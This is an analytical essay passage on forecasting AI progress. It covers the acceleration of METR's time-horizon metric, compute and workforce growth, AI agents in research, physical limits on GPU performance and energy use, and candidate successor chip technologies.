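The time horizon has grown faster since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40 percent acceleration starting in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

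If the time horizon is strictly proportional to compute, growth in compute should have accelerated when growth in the time horizon did, but the available figures don't show this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and that its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Sales of AI computing power have grown more slowly since 2024 than they did in 2023. The time horizon began growing faster at roughly the same time as models that reason at length before answering appeared. Methods can evidently improve in jumps that growth in compute doesn't predict, though Whitfill and colleagues could reasonably call this a one-time gain that leaves the long-run relation intact.

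Faster progress would also bring one-month tasks within reach sooner. A working month has about 167 hours, which is 6.4 doublings from two hours, roughly the best time horizon of mid-2025. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, systems reach one-month tasks in early 2029, as in the simple trend. If it doubles every five months, they get there in early 2028, and if it doubles every three months, in early 2027. OpenAI's projected slowdown would hardly have begun by then, so it would delay this milestone little or not at all, though it would still delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

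AI might also speed up AI research without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assumption, because their equation for methods includes experiments but no researchers, human or artificial. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in March 2026 agents completed an estimated 23 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46 percent, though people remained central to the work. OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent. A hypothetical question is weak evidence, but the answer suggests that compute isn't the only limit on their work.

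In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a second input. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, the research workforce would have to grow more than eightfold a year to cancel the slowdown. No company can hire that fast, although one might be able to add AI agents that fast for a while. But the agents also need chips, and the formula assumes that more researchers can always make up for missing experiments, which becomes doubtful when millions of agents share the same machines.

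### How much better can chips get?

With a fixed budget, growth depends on computing power per dollar, which also has physical limits. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when ordinary GPUs will reach them. Transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress in 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI extended both trends until transistors reach a minimum size, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. After that, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores become too simple to work well. In the median forecast, transistors reach their limit in 2030 and cores reach theirs in 2033, and performance then stays at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

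That ceiling applies to 32-bit operations without tensor cores, so it is less restrictive than it looks. Nvidia's B200 already does more than 2 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI also left out chips with several layers of transistors. It converted the ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, which appears to be a mistake, because a GPU that does 10¹⁴ operations per second does only about 10²² in total over three years. At a price of $10,000 per GPU, the ceiling would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

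Other estimates of the remaining progress differ widely. A 2022 industry roadmap projected that transistors would stop shrinking much after about 2028. In 2021 the writer Veedrac argued that chips could still fit 20 to 100 times as many transistors into the same area, depending on how well stacking works. Cotra expected computing power per dollar to level off at about a million times its 2020 value. At 1.4-fold growth a year, a 20-fold increase would take about 9 years, a 100-fold increase 14 years, and a million-fold increase 41 years.

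These figures partly measure different things, because Cotra also counted specialised designs and cheaper production. Production can keep getting cheaper after transistors stop shrinking, since a factory that makes the same chip for ten years eventually pays off its machines. But if Veedrac is right about density, most of Cotra's million-fold improvement would have to come from these other sources.

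Energy sets another limit. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always releases some heat. The minimum for one bit is

*k × T × ln 2*

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws 700 watts for about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases a thousand bits in its intermediate steps, the H100 uses about 240,000 times Landauer's minimum.

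The energy efficiency of GPUs has improved 1.28-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach the theoretical minimum energy use in about fifty years. Conventional transistors will probably stop improving much earlier. A transistor needs perhaps a hundred times the minimum to work reliably despite random thermal motion, which brings the limit almost twenty years closer. Chips also use much of their energy to move data along wires, and smaller transistors do little to reduce that.

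### What might come next

Engineers are working on several technologies that could continue the growth:

| Technology | What it could improve | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked layers of transistors | More transistors in the same area | Heat in the inner layers, and the cost of making each layer |
| Analogue computing inside memory | Less energy spent on moving data | Noise, and conversion to and from digital signals |
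| Optical computing | Fast multiplication and communication with little heat | Components much larger than transistors, and storage that remains electronic |
| Superconducting circuits | Very little energy per switch | Extreme cooling, and little memory in a given area |
| Reversible computing | Energy use below Landauer's minimum, because it avoids erasing bits | Slow operation and many more components |
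| Quantum computing | Much faster solutions to certain problems, such as factoring | No known large gain for ordinary neural-network training |

Some technologies that might extend the growth in computing power already have narrower uses. Memory makers stack cells in many layers, and optical links carry data between racks of chips. But no developer is known to have trained a leading AI model on analogue, optical, superconducting, reversible or quantum processors.

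Kurzweil would answer that a new technology has always taken over in time, and the failed warnings of the 1970s and 1990s are a good reason not to expect a complete stop in 2033. But clock speeds are an important exception. They levelled off in the mid-2000s, and in the twenty years since, nothing has restored the old rate of improvement for programs that have to run one step at a time.

Earlier successors were also on the market before they were needed. Companies were selling transistors while most computers still used vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits while most still used separate transistors. If GPUs level off in the mid-2030s, a comparable successor should be on sale, at least for special purposes, by about 2030.

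Even if a successor technology arrived on time, it probably wouldn't preserve the recent growth of training compute, because most of that growth came from larger budgets. With budgets fixed, computing power per dollar would have to grow fivefold a year to keep up the trend. It grew about 2.1-fold a year from 1985 to 1995, the fastest decade that Nordhaus found. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in training compute would take more than nine years, about twice as long as on the present trend.

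Spending on the largest training runs could keep growing for longer than past experience suggests if AI systems take on a large share of the world's work and make the economy grow faster. But that spending has been growing 3.5-fold a year, and even an economy that doubled every year couldn't support that for long.
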